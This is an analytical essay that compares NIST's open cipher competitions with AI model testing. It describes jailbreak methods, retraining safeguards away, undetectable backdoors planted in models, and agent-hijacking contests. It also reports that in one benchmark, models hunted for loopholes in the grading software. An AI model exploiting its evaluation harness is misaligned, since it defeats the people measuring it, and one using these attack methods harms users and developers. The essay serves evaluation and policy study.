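Dual EC DRBG is an algorithm for generating the random numbers that cryptographic software uses to make keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

The generator keeps a secret number, s, called its state. It also uses two fixed, public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Such a curve has a useful property: multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out which number someone used is infeasible. At each step, the generator does two things:

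1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, leaving off 16 bits.
2. It multiplies P by s and uses the horizontal coordinate of that point as its next state.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which reveals the next state. They can then predict every number the generator produces from that point on.

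NSA wrote the Dual EC algorithm and supplied its elliptic-curve points. According to Bernstein, NIST issued a draft standard containing Dual EC in December 2005. By March 2006 a researcher had shown that its output was not properly random, but NIST kept it in the final standard published that June. In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed how a backdoor could work. NIST nevertheless approved 73 products with Dual EC between 2008 and 2013.

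In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to switch to Dual EC. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

Unlike Skipjack, Dual EC was public, and outsiders found the problem less than two years after the draft appeared. The failure came afterward, when NIST left the algorithm in place. Publication could not settle whether anyone knew e, because elliptic curves make it infeasible to calculate e from the points P and Q. Outsiders would have needed a convincing account of how NSA chose them. This is a good reason to require a design rationale, which NIST had only encouraged for AES.

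An attacker can also take over someone else's backdoor. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, discovered unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's Q with a different point, which would have let whoever chose the new point decrypt customers' traffic.

NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013 and later removed it from the standard. In 2014 its outside advisory committee urged it to use open competitions where appropriate and to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge NSA's advice independently. NIST finished a new statement of its procedures in 2016. Smid lists the statement's principles as openness, balance, transparency, integrity and technical merit. The statement also describes steps to make NSA's contributions visible.

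### NSA's role in the open competitions

NIST consulted NSA before starting the AES competition, and NSA did not object. Smid describes a worry that people might think NIST had rigged the competition if NSA entered an algorithm and won, and another that NSA's staff might be angry and embarrassed if it lost. NSA chose not to enter.

NIST also worried that NSA might report a classified weakness in somebody else's candidate. NIST would then have had to reject the algorithm without telling the public why. The two agencies discussed this but found no good solution. NIST went ahead and hoped the situation would not arise, and it didn't. A government that restricts an AI model because of a classified test result will face the same problem.

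Some of NSA's AES work is public. NIST lists hardware designs that NSA wrote for each of the five finalists and a report, public since May 2000, on the finalists' hardware performance. NSA also told NIST that it considered the five finalists appropriate choices.

The post-quantum process has been more contentious. Bernstein thinks NSA surely knows how to break some of the submissions nobody has publicly broken, and he asks whether the agency has influenced NIST to select those. In 2022 he sued NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for records of its dealings with NSA. He cites as a precedent the digital signature standard NIST announced in 1991. A request under the same law led the government to acknowledge 142 pages of relevant records from NIST and 1,138 from NSA.

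NIST maintains that it made the post-quantum choices itself. Bernstein bases his suspicion on NSA's past conduct and on what he assumes it can do, and he does not identify a selected algorithm that NSA can break. The open process also limits what NSA could achieve by steering NIST, because the chosen algorithm would still have to survive years of public attack. But outsiders can't tell from cryptanalysis who influenced a choice among unbroken algorithms, so they need the records to find out.

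### Levels of access to an AI model

An AES candidate was either public or not, but AI developers can give testers many intermediate kinds of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send requests and read answers will miss important problems. Four levels cover most arrangements:

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can find | What stays hidden |
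|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The product that customers use | Jailbreaks that a customer could find | Whether the model or a filter blocked a request, and what the model could do without safeguards |
| Extra internal signals | The probability of each possible next word, filter scores or the model's private reasoning | Near misses, and signs that the model recognizes a test | Abilities that the model refuses to use |
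| No safeguards | A version without refusal training or filters | Dangerous capabilities | Abilities that further training would bring out |
| Full weights | A complete copy of the model | Attacks calculated from its internals, and the effects of retraining | How the developer trained it, and some backdoors |

Extra signals help because a refusal in a chat window looks the same whether or not the model nearly complied. A tester who sees the model's output probabilities can measure how likely it is to begin its answer with "Sure". The tester then changes the prompt at random, keeps any change that raises that probability, and repeats. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion broke several models' safeguards this way in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024).

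A tester who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to make an attack work, instead of guessing. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this approach to find strings of odd-looking text that made open-weight models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. A model whose weights are withheld may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks developed on another model.

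Retraining can be cheap, too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, undid much of the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's retraining service and had no access to the weights.

How much access testers need depends on the test. For a dangerous-capability test, they need at least a version without safeguards. In a safeguard test of a closed model, giving testers the full weights would make the result nearly meaningless, because they could train the refusals away, which a customer can't do.

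Testers should still get more access and information than a customer does. A team with 200 hours is trying to find the flaws that thousands of attackers might find over months, and information about the safeguards partly makes up for the difference. Anthropic has reported that government testers found flaws in its filters using unprotected models and internal documentation.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

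Testing with full access also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

They take the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest contractor could proceed as follows:

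1. The contractor generates a pair of keys for a digital signature scheme and builds the public key and the verification program into the model.
2. For each loan application, the model checks whether certain unimportant digits contain a message with a valid signature.
3. If they do, the model reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly like an honest model.

The contractor can now get any application approved by altering a few digits. To trigger the backdoor, a tester has to produce a valid signature without the private key, which means winning the forgery game that NIST uses to define security for signatures. If nobody can win that game, no tester can find an application on which the honest and dishonest models disagree. Seeing a few doctored applications would not help a tester make new ones, because the attacker in that game already sees valid signatures.

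Someone with the weights might notice the verification program, so the paper gives another construction, for one simple training method, in which the contractor tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The finished model looks honestly trained even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

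These proofs concern classifiers, which are much simpler than frontier models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor built into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Testers can't trigger the backdoor even if they have the weights, though an inspector might still notice its unusual structure.

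The results show that even a perfect test record can't prove that a model has no backdoor. They don't measure how often anyone plants such a backdoor, and most harmful behavior in AI models comes from ordinary training and is easier to find. Test results leave a buyer without evidence of how the model was made, just as users of Dual EC lacked evidence of how its points were chosen. The buyer could ask for records of the training data and code, and could require the trainer to take its random numbers from a public source.

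### What plays the part of the key

A cipher's key is a small secret that its owner can replace. AI systems have several secrets, and most of them make poor keys.

The weights are the most important secret. They are large and expensive to produce, and every customer depends on the same ones. If someone steals them, the developer can train a new model, but the thief keeps the old one and can remove its safeguards.

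The design of the safeguards is a worse thing to keep secret. A filter that works only because attackers don't know which phrases it looks for violates Kerckhoffs's principle, and attackers can learn what it blocks by varying a request and seeing which versions get through. A better filter would stop even attackers who had read a full description of it. Anthropic has published how it trains its filters from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, but it keeps the trained weights secret, and the protection still depends on that secrecy.

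An account password or hardware token is much more like a key. A developer might give approved biologists access to a less restricted model, and could cancel one person's access without affecting anyone else's. But this only controls who may use that model, and someone with an ordinary account could still find a jailbreak.

When a developer publishes the weights, refusal training and filters fail Kerckhoffs's test completely. One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, which leaves nothing to hide. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method would not stop someone who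 could find the right documents.

Secrecy does have some value as an extra layer of defense. Cryptanalysts can study a published cipher on their own computers without anyone noticing, while a person attacking a closed model has to send requests to the developer's servers. If the attacker needs thousands of attempts to work out how a filter behaves, the developer has time to notice and close the account.

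Developers give three main reasons for withholding more than this. They fear that criminals or foreign governments will steal the weights, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways an attacker might do so. They fear that competitors will copy the model, for example by training another model on its answers. They also fear misuse, because they can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

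Extra signals can also help people copy a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used word probabilities from OpenAI's public interface to reconstruct the final layer of two of its older models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

AES designers had much less to lose from publishing than AI developers do. They agreed in advance to let anyone use the winning algorithm without paying, and publishing a strong cipher mostly helps people protect themselves. An AI developer earns its income from the model, and publishing the weights would let outsiders use a dangerous capability as well as test it.

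These reasons justify withholding the weights of a dangerous model, but they are weaker for a description of its safeguards. Such a description would help attackers somewhat, but it would help them a great deal only if the safeguards were already weak. Organizers can measure how much it helps by giving one team the full description and a similarly skilled team only an ordinary user account. If the informed team finds a universal jailbreak in 20 hours and the other needs 200, most of the apparent protection came from secrecy, and the developer should expect to lose it when the design leaks.

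## Recruiting attackers and giving them time

Publishing a design lets people attack it, but someone capable still has to spend months doing so, and NIST had no money to pay for that. According to Smid, the AES team also expected that any research budget would go to a single contractor and exclude everyone else. So NIST held a contest in which designers competed for the honor of having their cipher become a government standard, and others could try to prevent that by finding weaknesses in it.

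### Why cryptographers attacked for free

Most of the attackers had salaries from universities or companies that wanted them to publish. An attack on an AES candidate made a good paper because the target was well known and the designer had said exactly what it should withstand. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) reports that cryptographers submitted 28 papers for the second AES conference and 21 got a place on the formal program.

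Attackers could also get credit for partial success. Few people break a whole cipher, so cryptographers attack weakened versions with fewer rounds and publish the results. During the first evaluation round, they reported attacks on six-round versions of CRYPTON and DFC and on nine- and ten-round versions of E2. NIST did not consider any one of these attacks serious enough to eliminate a candidate, but they helped it compare the designs.

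The 15 teams also had a reason to look for flaws in each other's designs, because they were competing for what might be a single place. Lars Knudsen, who helped design Serpent, and Vincent Rijmen, who helped design Rijndael, attacked LOKI97. Three members of the Twofish team attacked FROG, and designers of Serpent and Twofish jointly attacked MAGENTA. A rival may exaggerate a flaw, but anyone could check these attacks against the published designs, and NIST verified the ones on LOKI97 and MAGENTA.

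The prize also mattered to people who had not entered. Companies would build AES into products around the world, and cryptographers would study and use it for decades. Someone who found a serious flaw in a leading candidate could change which cipher became the standard.

These incentives reward people for finding something. A cryptographer who spends three months on a candidate without finding a weakness usually has nothing to publish, and NIST may never hear about the attempt. If nobody has published an attack on a candidate, NIST therefore has to work out whether people tried and failed or never tried.

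### Too few attackers for too many candidates

NIST's figures for AES show how thin the early attention was.

| | First evaluation round | Second evaluation round |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 15 | 5 |
| Comment period | August 1998 to April 1999 | August 1999 to May 2000 |
| Conference papers submitted | 28 (1.9 per candidate) | 37 (7.4 per candidate) |
| Sets of public comments | 56 (3.7 per candidate) | 136 (27 per candidate) |

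The averages are a rough guide, since some papers compared several candidates and others were about speed rather than security. They also don't show how unevenly people spread their effort. In 1999 Nechvatal and colleagues wrote that NIST had received no comments on the security of some candidates, while people were reporting breaks of others. They gave this as one reason NIST could not choose the finalists by a numerical score.

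They also noted that a simple design may be easier to analyze, "especially in a restricted timeframe". A complicated candidate can survive because few people have had time to understand it. Even the five finalists may have had too little attention. Cryptographers in NESSIE, a European evaluation project, told NIST that the effort spent on the finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had put into DES.

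In NIST's final report on the SHA-3 competition, Chang and colleagues compared how deeply the finalists had been analyzed instead of counting papers. They judged that Keccak, the winner, had received a significant amount of cryptanalysis, but had not been analyzed quite as deeply as three of the finalists it beat.

The post-quantum process started with 69 candidates, and attackers quickly broke the weakest. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) counts eight that attackers had hit by the end of 2017, within days of publication. Attackers had broken 21 by the end of the first evaluation round in January 2019. But NIST still has trouble finding enough people to attack the candidates. In December 2025, well into the second evaluation round for additional signatures, Liu asked the mailing list on NIST's behalf for more attempts to break the candidates, particularly those that had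 changed a lot (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Less than eight months later, Anthropic announced an attack that AI had found on HAWK, one of the candidates.

NIST's own decisions may affect where attackers look. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed the 48 post-quantum candidates that nobody had broken by the end of the first evaluation round. NIST kept 28 and dropped 20. By November 2023, attackers had broken 10 of the 28 it kept (36%) and 2 of the 20 it dropped (10%), so by this measure NIST did worse than random choice would have on average.

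Bernstein offers two explanations and says both could be true. NIST may have favored fast algorithms, which may be weaker. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the candidates NIST kept, in which case some of the dropped ones are just as weak but nobody has looked hard enough. He did not test either. The numbers are also less striking than they seem, because four of the ten relied on the same kind of mathematics and were broken together.

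Organizers can try to direct attackers toward particular candidates, but weaknesses in the others may then go unnoticed. eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, named 10 of its 27 second-phase candidates that it most wanted people to study. F-FCSR was not among the ten. The organizers still selected it for the final list, then removed it five months later because someone had broken it.

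More time helps only if people spend it looking for attacks. Some attacks take years to find because each idea depends on the one before, and adding people would not speed them up much. Others take years because the few people who could find them are busy with something else. An organizer who can't tell which reason applies should at least record how many hours people spend on each target, including hours that produce nothing.

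### Public contests on AI models

AI contests have attracted far more attempts than NIST's competitions, in far less time. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a contest to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a file system. Contestants tried to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behavior, such as revealing confidential information or using a tool for a forbidden action. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and about 62,000 successes, including many against each model.

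The success rate ranged from 1.47% of attempts, against a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.49%, against Llama 3.3 70B. The lowest rate still represents 1,613 successful attacks. The rates also depend on how contestants behaved, because a contestant who sends 50 hopeless requests before a good one makes a model look more robust than one who plans the attack first.

A second Gray Swan contest tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an agent will read. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Contestants' time is therefore most useful on the most robust models, since organizers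 can replay the successful attacks on the rest themselves.

The 2023 DEF CON contest drew more people but gave them less time. The organizers' *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) reports that 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. They worked in 50-minute sessions, long enough to try a few ideas but not to develop a new method.

The following year's DEF CON exercise was closer to NIST's approach because attackers tested what the designers had said about their own work, as they did with AES candidates. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *To Err is AI*. The target was OLMo, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 495 people took part. To earn a bounty, they had to show that the model's documentation needed correcting, for example because OLMo behaved in a way that its stated purpose and limits did not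 cover. A panel from the developer judged the reports.

In August 2025, OpenAI also published the weights of its target, gpt-oss-20b, and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unknown flaws, such as deception or deliberate underperformance on tests.

| | AES, second evaluation round | UK institute and Gray Swan, 2025 | DEF CON, 2023 | OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
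| Time | Nine months | 30 days | One weekend, in 50-minute sessions | About three weeks |
| Pay | Nothing from NIST | $171,800, shared by 161 people | Graphics cards for top scorers | $500,000 prize fund |
| Credit | Signed papers and conference talks | A leaderboard of user names, and job interviews for the top ten | A leaderboard | Recognition for the winners |
| Publication | Attackers publish their own work, and NIST posts all comments | Gray Swan publishes statistics, and sponsoring developers get the full attack data | Organizers publish a report and data | OpenAI promised a report and a set of confirmed findings |
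| Choice of targets | NIST picks the finalists, and attackers decide what to attack in them | Organizers pick the models and the 44 behaviors | Organizers pick the models and the tasks | OpenAI picks the model and suggests topics, and contestants choose the flaw |

The prize money in the Gray Swan contest was less than $3 per successful attack. Thousands of people entered, and the 161 who won anything got an average of about $1,070. That may be enough for a hobbyist, but it would not pay a specialist to spend six months on one model. NIST paid nothing, but a good attack could help someone get a university job. A high place on a leaderboard is harder to use that way, especially under a pseudonym like "Bob1", who tied for the most successes.

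Contest rules also affect what people look for. Gray Swan ranked contestants by how many combinations of model and behavior they successfully attacked, then by speed. The top five tied at 924, which is exactly 21 times 44, so they had probably succeeded at almost everything and their scores no longer showed who was best. A scoring rule like this encourages people to reuse a method that works, while academic journals discourage reuse because they won't publish the same attack twice.

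But the Gray Swan contest spread attacks across its targets more evenly than NIST did. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not all concentrate on the famous ones, and the scoring gave them a reason to try every model. As a result, 20 of the 22 models received between about 57,000 and 119,000 attempts each; the other two had joined late.

Seven models stayed anonymous after the contest because their developers asked Gray Swan not to name them. Designers in a NIST competition don't have that option. A developer that can see its result before deciding whether to be named has an obvious reason to stay anonymous if the result is bad, and customers then learn nothing about that product. Organizers should hide the names during the contest but require every developer to agree beforehand to have its models named afterward.

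### Permission to attack

Anyone could attack Rijndael without permission, but testing a closed AI model requires an account with the developer, whose terms of service usually forbid trying to bypass safeguards. The developer can close the account, and the tester may also worry about a lawsuit. A contest removes these risks only for its participants, and only for the tasks and dates it covers.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. It has two parts:

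- Developers would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws.
- Developers would also protect such testers from losing their accounts. They could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an appeal with independent review.

A promise of protection from lawsuits has limited value without a promise of continued access, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a project can't finish it.

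The main objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. To the developer, a person testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon looks the same as a person who wants to make one. Approving researchers in advance deals with much of this problem, but it favors people at well-known institutions, and many of the best entrants in public contests have no such affiliation. An appeal process is open to more people, but it helps them only after they have been suspended. Developers could offer both and still block the most dangerous answers while a case is under review.

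A promise from a developer also cannot bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told them not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether this policy covers testing a model for bias or harmful advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for AI researchers, largely because it thought their difficulties came from platforms controlling access rather than from copyright law.

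Contestants can run open-weight models without an account that the developer could suspend, which is one reason these models make good targets for a public contest. For closed models, an organizer should get written permission from the developer before recruiting anyone. The permission should cover any software the contestants use, name a person who can restore a suspended account within a day, and remain in force after the contest for anyone who needs to repeat a result.

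### AI systems as attackers

NIST has always depended on a small group of people, and AI models can now do some of their work. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested five models on 191 algorithms, most of them candidates that lost in NIST's competitions. Each model received an algorithm's source code and had to write a program that would win an attack game, such as forging a signature or recovering a key. The researchers then reran each program with fresh secrets to see whether it still won.

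People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the algorithms. The weakest model, GLM-5.2, broke 32 of these algorithms, and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. Some of this success may come from memory rather than skill, because the published attacks could have been in the models' training data.

The other 142 are a better test, since almost none had a known practical attack. Between them, the models broke 14 of these at full strength. The models also attacked weakened versions, such as those with shorter keys or fewer cipher rounds. Including these versions, Mythos 5 succeeded against 61 of the 142 algorithms and GLM-5.2 against 24.

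Two of the full-strength results exposed design flaws that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported before. Two models independently found one in SpoC, a candidate in NIST's competition for lightweight ciphers. The other was in KINDI, whose designers had published a security proof with an error.

KINDI is one of the 20 candidates in Bernstein's dropped group, and he had listed it as unbroken. Counting it would raise that group's failures from two to three. This is only one case, but it fits his suspicion that some dropped candidates look strong because nobody has studied them closely. A person choosing a research topic in 2026 had little reason to pick a scheme that NIST rejected in 2019, but someone running software can easily include it with all the others.

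AI attackers are less independent of one another than human attackers are. Fluri and colleagues found that the five models identified largely the same weaknesses and differed mainly in whether they could turn them into working programs. All five solved the same 24 of the 49 easier problems, and none solved SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE. An organizer therefore gets less variety from running five models than from recruiting five research groups.

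AI models may also attack the contest instead of the target. When a full-strength algorithm looked secure, most of the models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software. This failed because the researchers had kept the secrets in a separate machine environment. Organizers of AI contests need the same separation, and their rules should state whether exploiting a loophole in the grading software counts.

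Safeguards can also keep out legitimate attackers. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work. They had access to Mythos 5 only because some of the team worked at Anthropic. If the best AI attackers are available mainly to their developers' staff and partners, a formally open contest will favor those people.

AI models can also attack other AI models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write test questions for a chatbot and another to detect offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies, far more than a small team could have collected by hand.

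### Checking the results

When attempting an attack takes little effort, organizers can run out of people to check the results. Checking takes more work when nobody can run the attack. Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a faster attack on a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds. This was a modest improvement on work from 2013, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), and it does not threaten the full cipher. The attack needs about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it, and people had to check the mathematics instead.

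The model took a week to find the attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not experts in cryptography and spent several hundred hours learning what they needed to know. The model's attack on a 13-round version of another cipher, LEA, was easier to check because they could choose a random key and see whether the program recovered it. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography.

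The AES search cost about $100,000 in computing. An organizer with that much money can now start an AI search whenever they like, but the number of people able to judge the result stays about the same.

Even a working attack needs some human judgment. In CryptanalysisBench, the software could confirm that a program had won the game but not why. The researchers traced the 14 successes against full-strength versions to two design flaws, two gaps in specifications and ten programming errors. A designer can fix a programming error without changing the algorithm, whereas a design flaw may end the algorithm's chances of selection. Each model also had eight or nine successes against weakened versions that resulted from the researchers' mistakes in weakening them.

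Checking an attack on an AI model takes an extra step, because someone first has to decide whether the answer was harmful. Gray Swan used automated judges for its 1.8 million attempts. The UK AI Security Institute helped calibrate the judges and reviewed contestants' appeals by hand. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of the failed attempts, they would add about 17,000 false successes to the 62,000 reported. Appeals would catch few of these errors, because contestants have no reason to appeal a success they were wrongly given.

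Answers about weapons need specialist graders, who are scarce. If two biologists each spend half an hour grading an answer, a thousand answers would take 1,000 hours of their combined time. Organizers should therefore estimate how many results the graders can handle before deciding how many attackers, human or AI, to invite. They could ask contestants to submit only their best few attacks, each with a record that lets the organizers repeat it, and use software to discard those that fail when repeated.

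## Grading attacks and choosing among candidates

Once organizers know that an attack works, they have to decide how much it matters. Many of the attacks NIST had to consider when comparing candidate ciphers affected only a few keys, needed impossible amounts of data, or worked only on a weakened version of the cipher.

### Major and lesser attacks on the AES candidates

After the first evaluation round, Nechvatal and colleagues sorted the reported attacks on the 15 AES candidates into major and lesser ones. Five candidates had major attacks against them.

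| Candidate | What attackers reported | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| DEAL | The version with a 192-bit key is no more secure than the version with a 128-bit key | Users of the longer key get no extra security |
| FROG | About one key in a billion is weak, and attacking a weak key takes about 2^56 operations | DES also has 2^56 keys, few enough for a machine built in 1998 to search them all in about nine days |
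| HPC | With 128-bit keys, one key in 256 has about a billion equivalents that encrypt identically | For those keys, random guessing succeeds after about 2^98 tries instead of 2^128 |
| LOKI97 | Attacks need only about 2^56 messages, either chosen by the attacker or merely known | The cipher falls far short of 128-bit security |
| MAGENTA | One attack needs about 2^64 chosen messages, and another needs 2^33 known messages and 2^97 steps | 2^97 steps is about two billion times less work than trying every key |

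The lesser attacks posed much less practical danger. Two papers independently reported that CRYPTON had 2^32 (about four billion) weak 256-bit keys, but a randomly chosen key has only one chance in 2^224 of being weak. FROG's weak keys were common enough that a system with billions of users would probably have included some. An attack on six of DFC's eight rounds needed about 2^129 evaluations of a single round. This is roughly the work of 2^126 encryptions, hardly faster than trying every 128-bit key.

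No lesser attack eliminated a candidate by itself, but NIST dropped CRYPTON, DFC, E2 and SAFER+. It also dropped CAST-256, although nobody had reported a security flaw in it. In each case NIST could point to a rival that did the same job better. CRYPTON and E2 resembled Rijndael and Twofish but were slower on most machines and had smaller security margins. CAST-256 and SAFER+ were slow, cautious designs like Serpent, but Serpent needed less memory than CAST-256 and had a larger security margin than SAFER+. DFC was fast on 64-bit processors, but Rijndael was about as fast there and much better elsewhere.

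The five candidates with major attacks were also among the slowest, so NIST never had to choose between a fast cipher with a serious flaw and a slow one without.

### The security margin

The five finalists had no known attacks on their full versions, so NIST looked at attacks on versions with fewer rounds. A cipher's security margin is the gap between the full algorithm and the strongest weakened version that someone has attacked. An attack on seven of ten rounds proves nothing about the full cipher, but cryptanalysts usually build on earlier attacks, so designers want a large margin.

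People disagreed about how to measure that distance. In 1999 Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, estimated how many cipher rounds each candidate needed to resist known attacks. He combined published results with educated guesses and added two rounds as a cushion. By his figures, Serpent had 88% more rounds than it needed, the largest margin of any candidate, and Twofish had 14% more. NIST also calculated margins without the cushion, using the largest number of rounds anyone had attacked. By that measure, Twofish had a margin of 166% and Serpent had 113%.

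By 2000 the usual measure was the total number of rounds in a cipher divided by the most rounds anyone had attacked. For Rijndael with a 128-bit key this ratio is 10/7, or about 1.4, and for Serpent it is 32/9, or about 3.6. The comparison is slightly unfair to Serpent, because the nine-round attack works only against 256-bit keys. With a 128-bit key, the most rounds anyone had attacked was six, which gives 32/6, or about 5.3.

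The table gives the ratios for all five finalists, calculated from the attacks that Nechvatal and colleagues list in NIST's final report.

| Finalist | Attacked with a 128-bit key | Attacked with a 256-bit key | NIST's description of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | No attack faster than trying every key | 21 of 32 (1.5) | High |
| RC6 | 14 of 20 (1.4) | 15 of 20 (1.3) | Adequate |
| Rijndael | 7 of 10 (1.4) | 9 of 14 (1.6) | Adequate |
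| Serpent | 6 of 32 (5.3) | 9 of 32 (3.6) | High |
| Twofish | 6 of 16 (2.7) | 6 of 16 (2.7) | High |

For MARS, the ratio of total rounds to rounds attacked depends on how the rounds are counted. Half of its 32 cipher rounds mix the data without using the key. If an analyst counts only the other 16, attackers reached five of them (a ratio of 3.2) with the mixing rounds present, or 11 (a ratio of 1.5) with the mixing rounds removed. Cipher rounds also differ in how much data they change. Rijndael and Serpent change the whole block in each round, while MARS, RC6 and Twofish need two rounds to change a full word of data.

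The attacks also differ in what they require. The seven-round attack on Rijndael needs nearly all of the 2^128 possible message blocks, and the nine-round attack works only if the victim encrypts messages under 256 keys related in a way the attacker chose. NIST noted that most of these attacks would arguably be harder to carry out than trying every key, because they need so much data and memory.

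NIST's most important objection was that the ratio penalizes designs that attract more scrutiny. Rijndael was simple, and its designers had already published an attack on its predecessor, Square, which gave other people a place to start. Twofish was complicated, and NIST knew of nobody outside its own team who had attacked a version changed only by removing rounds. Some of the difference between 2.7 and 1.4 may therefore reflect how many people had tried. The ratio also favors novel designs, since cryptanalysts need time to develop attacks on unfamiliar techniques, and it is a poor predictor of how well a cipher will resist a completely new method of attack.

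NIST therefore used the number of cipher rounds attacked only as "a first approximation". It admitted that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

### Seven cipher rounds in 2000 and seven in 2026

AES has since had another quarter-century of attacks, which gives some idea of how fast a margin shrinks. With a 128-bit key, the best practical measure of progress is the cost of attacking seven cipher rounds:

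| Year | Messages needed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Nearly all 2^128 possible blocks | 2^120 |
| 2010 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2013 | 2^105 | 2^99 |
| 2026 | 2^105 | 2^89 to 2^91 |

The 2026 result is the one that Anthropic researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, explain that it extends a family of "meet-in-the-middle" attacks, which have two stages:

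1. The attacker first studies the middle four cipher rounds. Suppose 256 blocks that differ in only one byte go into them, and the attacker records one byte of each result. A list of 256 bytes could take 2^2048 forms, but four cipher rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of these. The attacker stores the possible lists in a table.
2. The attacker then collects real encrypted messages, guesses the key bytes that affect the outer cipher rounds and uses the guess to undo those cipher rounds. If the resulting list is in the table, the guess is probably right.

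Each key byte that the attacker can avoid guessing divides the number of guesses by 256. In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir avoided guessing one key byte on the input side. That byte affected only the order of the list of values, so they ignored the order and recorded how often each value occurred.

The model found a way to avoid another byte, on the output side. That byte acts on the list through AES's substitution table, and the designers built this table around a simple operation, taking the inverse of a number in a special arithmetic with only 256 numbers. As a result, each value *g* that the attacker can calculate from the encrypted messages has a simple relation to a value *d* that the attacker knew when building the table:

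*g* = *s*²/*d* + *s*

Here *s* is a byte inside the cipher that the attacker doesn't know. Subtracting one *g* from another removes the *s* at the end, and dividing one such difference by another removes the *s*². The result depends only on values of *d*, so the attacker can look it up without guessing the key byte. The actual fingerprint combines all the pairs, so it doesn't depend on their order.

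Calculating the fingerprint in the obvious way takes as much work as it saves. With several shortcuts, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack, depending on how one counts the operations. It still needs 2^105 chosen messages, which would take about 20 trillion years to read at a terabyte per second.

Other cryptographers were working on the same weakness. A day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (2026), which also uses the inversion step to reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack.

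Between 2000 and 2026, the work needed to attack seven cipher rounds fell by a factor of about a billion, but the number of attacked cipher rounds stayed at seven. The ratio is still 10/7 because it doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. Anthropic also reports a practical attack on six cipher rounds of Serpent with a 128-bit key, where published attacks had needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages. Attacks on Serpent had already reached six rounds in 2000.

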